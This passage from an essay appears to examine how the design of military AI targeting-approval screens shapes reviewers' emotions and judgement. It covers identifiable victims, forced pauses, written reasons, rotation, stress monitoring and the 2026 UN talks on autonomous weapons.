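Every screen has some emotional effect, including version A with its countdown and green button, so version B is not manipulative merely because its designer expects the children's ages to have one. In *Why emotions and works of art are pertinent*, Danielsen and Roeser (2025) defend eliciting emotions on purpose. They argue that emotions draw attention to people's needs and values, and that art can therefore help people reflect on the risks of AI. But a visitor to an exhibition, unlike someone using either screen,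 can think for as long as they like and then walk away.

A better defence is that version B adds facts that matter to the decision. The speech balloon that Zhang and colleagues animated to look angry shifted people's certainty without adding any information about the dilemma. A designer should be willing to explain to reviewers why each item is on the screen, and the item should still seem relevant afterwards. The children's ages pass this test, but a photograph of them smiling is more doubtful, because it mostly shows how appealing they look, and reviewers may feel more for children who resemble their own.

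A more serious problem is that a few vividly presented people can draw concern away from a larger number of others. In *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007), Small, Loewenstein and Slovic gave people five dollars for completing a survey and invited them to donate some of it. People who read about one named girl gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14. Those who received both gave $1.43. On version B, the two children could similarly draw concern away from the 60 soldiers.

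An army might do better to describe both groups in the same way, either as people or as numbers, than to put the larger number next to the individuals, as version B does. In the donation experiment, combining the two mostly reduced sympathy for the girl instead of extending it to everyone else. Giving away survey money is very different from approving a strike, so the army would have to test this on reviewers.

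Enemies can also exploit reviewers' emotions. The chapter by van Diggelen and colleagues lists human shields, weapons hidden in hospitals and manipulated videos among the ways an enemy may turn an army's moral standards against it. An enemy who knew about version B might bring children to a rocket site or fake evidence that they live there. However, the law already requires attackers to count civilians, so the enemy has this incentive regardless of the screen's design. The risk of fake evidence is a good reason to show where each item came from and when. Reports of enemy atrocities need the same precaution, because an enemy, or an ally with its own aims, could use a false one to make reviewers angry enough to strike.

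An army could compare the two versions by adding files with known errors to a training exercise and counting the results as in the table of three reviewers. It should also change one feature at a time. Version B differs from version A in seven ways, so if reviewers did better with B, the reason might be the translation note rather than the family. The army could then use Devitt's interview questions to find where on each screen reviewers stopped feeling responsible.

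### Forced pauses and written reasons

A forced pause keeps the "Approve" button locked for a set time, or until the reviewer has opened the evidence. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested related designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Their 199 participants chose healthier ingredients for meals with the help of an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's, some had to wait for its advice, and some had to ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance on the AI compared with showing an explanation alongside its advice. Participants disliked the most effective designs the most, so an army that chooses software by its analysts' preferences may well get a design that does less to prevent over-reliance.

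The experiment supports making people think before they see a score, but it didn't measure emotion. A minute's delay may be long enough for the shock of "launching soon" to fade, but it won't do much about grief for a friend. An empty pause may also achieve nothing, because a busy reviewer will use it to start on the next file. A pause is more useful if it comes with a task, such as getting the translation checked. It is unsuitable on a ship with a missile seconds away.

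An army could also require a written reason before each approval. The best evidence for this concerns incidental anger, which is unrelated to the decision being made. In *Sober Second Thought* (1998), Lerner, Goldberg and Tetlock used a film clip to make some participants angry and then asked them to judge unrelated cases in which someone's negligence had injured another person. Anger made participants more punitive if they expected to remain anonymous. It had much less effect on those who expected to explain their judgements, although they were just as angry.

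Writing a justification could help a commander who lost two soldiers yesterday. But someone who has already decided will usually look for reasons to support the decision, so a good form would come before the choice and ask what would make the target a mistake. With a bad form, reviewers would soon be pasting "valid military target" into hundreds of entries. Software that drafts the justification, as Maven reportedly does, removes most of the benefit because the reviewer only has to agree with it.

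The army should ask people for reasons only when they want to approve, because having to explain every "Check first" would discourage them from raising doubts that the form should collect.

### Rotation, rest and realistic training

A screen that makes reviewers feel more also tires them more. If each file takes half an hour, a reviewer can finish at most 16 in an eight-hour shift, and fewer with proper breaks. If the army expects hundreds, reviewers will skip over details such as the children's ages. Showing them who lives in a house makes sense only if the army also limits how many houses they review.

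The studies of radar operators' attention and of long working weeks among US Air Force drone crews provide reasonable support for giving operators rest. But neither shows that rest improves moral judgement, and missing a signal on a screen is different from failing to care about a family.

Rotating crews, unlike resting them, loses knowledge about the person being watched. A crew that takes over on the last day of a three-week watch sees a man with crates, without knowing what the first crew learned about Christo, which is that he delivers food. An army can reduce this loss by rotating people between cases rather than during one, and by having the old crew brief the new one in person. It could also let analysts follow some of their own cases through to the damage assessment, so that the people who approve targets sometimes learn what happened to those targets. This would expose analysts to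 distress that they now mostly avoid, so the army would have to provide time and care afterwards.

Giving operators less control isn't a reliable way to protect them. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on drone swarm operators, points out that they may see detailed data about people's bodies but have no direct way to care for those people. A constant flow of information can also give operators an exaggerated sense of control. On this account, tests of a system that passes tasks back and forth between person and machine should have to show that operators perform well and also that they stay well under long exposure, which a one-hour trial of version B could not show.

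Training can prepare people for feelings before they have to act on them. On 19 November 2005, US Marines killed 24 civilians in the Iraqi town of Haditha after a roadside bomb killed a fellow Marine. Five men who had been in a car nearby were among the first to die. In a University of Oxford (2019) lecture, Regan considered why Staff Sergeant Frank Wuterich fired at them so quickly. Regan argued that the right emotion could have countered the emotions that made the men look like a threat, and slowed Wuterich just enough for reasoning to have some influence.

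This is speculation about one man's mind, but it identifies something a classroom lesson on the law might miss. A soldier who has two seconds to decide has no time to recall a rule. *Training for Heat-of-the-Moment Thinking* recommends adding three exercises to realistic training before deployment. In affect labelling, soldiers put a feeling into words, such as "I'm angry about the bomb". In goal-setting, they might decide in advance to look at a person's hands before firing. In perspective-taking, they imagine the scene as the other person sees it, perhaps as a driver who has just heard an explosion and doesn't know what the soldiers want.

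These recommendations are not based on tests of the exercises themselves. The ethics programme for the American brigade in Iraq had encouraging results, but it used film clips and discussion. Realism is also limited because trainees know that nobody will die. An exercise can reproduce a missing translator and a three-minute limit quite well, and probably the fear of looking foolish by asking for more time, but it can't reproduce grief.

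Developers should take part as well. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend immersing the people concerned in a morally sensitive task to learn which values are at stake. They applied some of their methods with military users to a search-and-rescue mission involving robots. The developer who chose seven as Christo's threshold could spend a day approving targets at that threshold, then learn which targets were civilians. Alarm at the result would be useful if it led the developer to reconsider the threshold.

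### Software that detects stress

An army could also monitor its reviewers and intervene when they are in a bad state. Lindelauf and colleagues mention detecting drowsiness or fatigue from brain signals. Other systems use heart rate, sweating, voice or eye movements. After an alert, software could suggest a break, slow the flow of files, call a second reviewer or, as Greipl hopes, help the reviewer regulate their emotions.

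Even a fairly good detector of exhaustion would raise many false alarms. Suppose 20 of 200 reviewers are too exhausted to judge well. A detector that finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 20% of the others will flag 16 exhausted reviewers and 36 who are fit to work, so only about 31% of its alerts will be correct.

The detector also doesn't show why a reviewer's heart is racing. The cause may be four weeks of night shifts, a quarrel at home or the two children in Christo's house. The children are a reason to look at the file again, and the army would be foolish to treat a reaction to them as a fault in the reviewer. If supervisors replaced everyone whose pulse rose, upsetting files would gradually go to reviewers who aren't upset by them. A supervisor who wanted more approvals could do this deliberately, using medical care as a pretext.

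Monitoring operators' emotions also invades their privacy, and a soldier can't refuse it as easily as a civilian can. A record of someone's fear could affect their promotion or discipline. Operators who worry about this will learn to hide their reactions or avoid the sensor, just as drone operators may conceal symptoms to keep working. An enemy who obtained the data could also attack when a headquarters' staff were close to exhaustion.

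The safest version would show its reading only to the reviewer and delete it at the end of the shift. The reviewer could then ask for rest or a colleague's opinion, and any doubt already recorded about a target would stay on the file. If supervisors can remove reviewers, inspectors should check how often the removed reviewers had objected to targets. If they had objected to 20% of files, for example, compared with an average of 5% for all reviewers, the difference would justify an investigation. It wouldn't prove that supervisors were punishing dissent, because exhausted people may object more often.

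An army often doesn't need a sensor, because it already knows how long people have been awake and how many files they have reviewed, and it can limit both without learning anything about their feelings.

### Who should set the level?

The commander of an operation is poorly suited to decide how emotionally involved the reviewers should be, because a commander who needs more targets by evening has a reason to prefer version A. So does a company whose customers judge its software by speed. Letting each reviewer choose isn't much better, because the reviewers who most need to know about the children may be the first to switch off the line that mentions them.

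*A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles* (Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd et al., 2024) treats responsible AI as a matter for governance, design and operation together, with experience from each informing the others. For the approval screen, this suggests that a defence ministry should set minimum conditions, developers should build them in, and reviewers' reports should lead to changes in both the conditions and the design. The conditions could require the screen to show any civilians known to be at a site and the age of the evidence, and to offer a way to ask for a check. Commanders could add conditions but could not remove any without leaving a record.

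A single standard won't fit every operation. *Operationalising responsible AI in the military domain* points out that the norms for using military AI depend heavily on context, which leaves developers and operators unsure what responsible use requires in a given case. A ministry would need at least separate conditions for missile defence and for planned attacks on buildings.

Emotions also influence ministries and parliaments. After an attack that kills hundreds of people, an angry public may want its army to stop worrying about who lives in the houses it targets. Governments should therefore decide in peacetime on the minimum degree of emotional involvement they require, publish it and make it slow to change.

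### What official texts require

Existing international texts give a ministry little guidance about emotion. The non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, asks states to train people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand what it can and can't do, so that they can make judgements suited to the context and reduce the risk of automation bias. This provision doesn't mention emotion, so a state could satisfy it with a course on error rates alone. A good course would also cover the relief that people may feel when a system gives them a score.

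Talks at the United Nations in Geneva have concentrated on autonomous weapons. The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a draft by a group of government experts, defines these weapons much as the US Department of Defense does. Version B would fall outside the definition because a person still has to approve the strike. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) urged states to keep the definition in the group's draft report. The definition makes sense for a treaty on autonomous weapons, but it leaves out the systems that give reviewers the most opportunity to feel something before an attack.

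Some provisions of the draft still bear on emotion indirectly, though they don't specify what the person responsible should feel. According to a Reuters report in ThePrint, the version under discussion in March 2026 proposed "context appropriate human judgment and control". Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a treaty, welcomed the draft's statement that responsibility can't pass to machines. To exercise judgement and bear responsibility, a person needs time and information, and useful doubt depends on both.

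The experts adopted their final report in September. Human Rights Watch (2026), in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, considers it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, although it thinks the report doesn't fully reflect states' progress. In November, a majority of states wanted to begin negotiations. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia rejected the word "negotiate" and the conference decided instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". A reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" disappeared from the text during the last night.

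Løvold regards this as a failure, because any state can block agreement and nobody has settled whether the instrument will be binding. Russia and the United States have argued that existing law is enough. The wording Løvold quotes contains nothing about emotion, and the decision leaves the instrument's content open.

A treaty probably shouldn't require anyone to feel dread or compassion, since inspectors couldn't verify it and soldiers can't produce feelings on command. It could require the conditions in which such feelings are useful, such as enough time to read a file, an honest account of who is likely to die, and protection for reviewers who ask for another check. Until states agree on such requirements, each defence ministry will decide for itself whether to show reviewers only "Expected civilian casualties: 3" or to tell them that the three people are a grandmother and two children.
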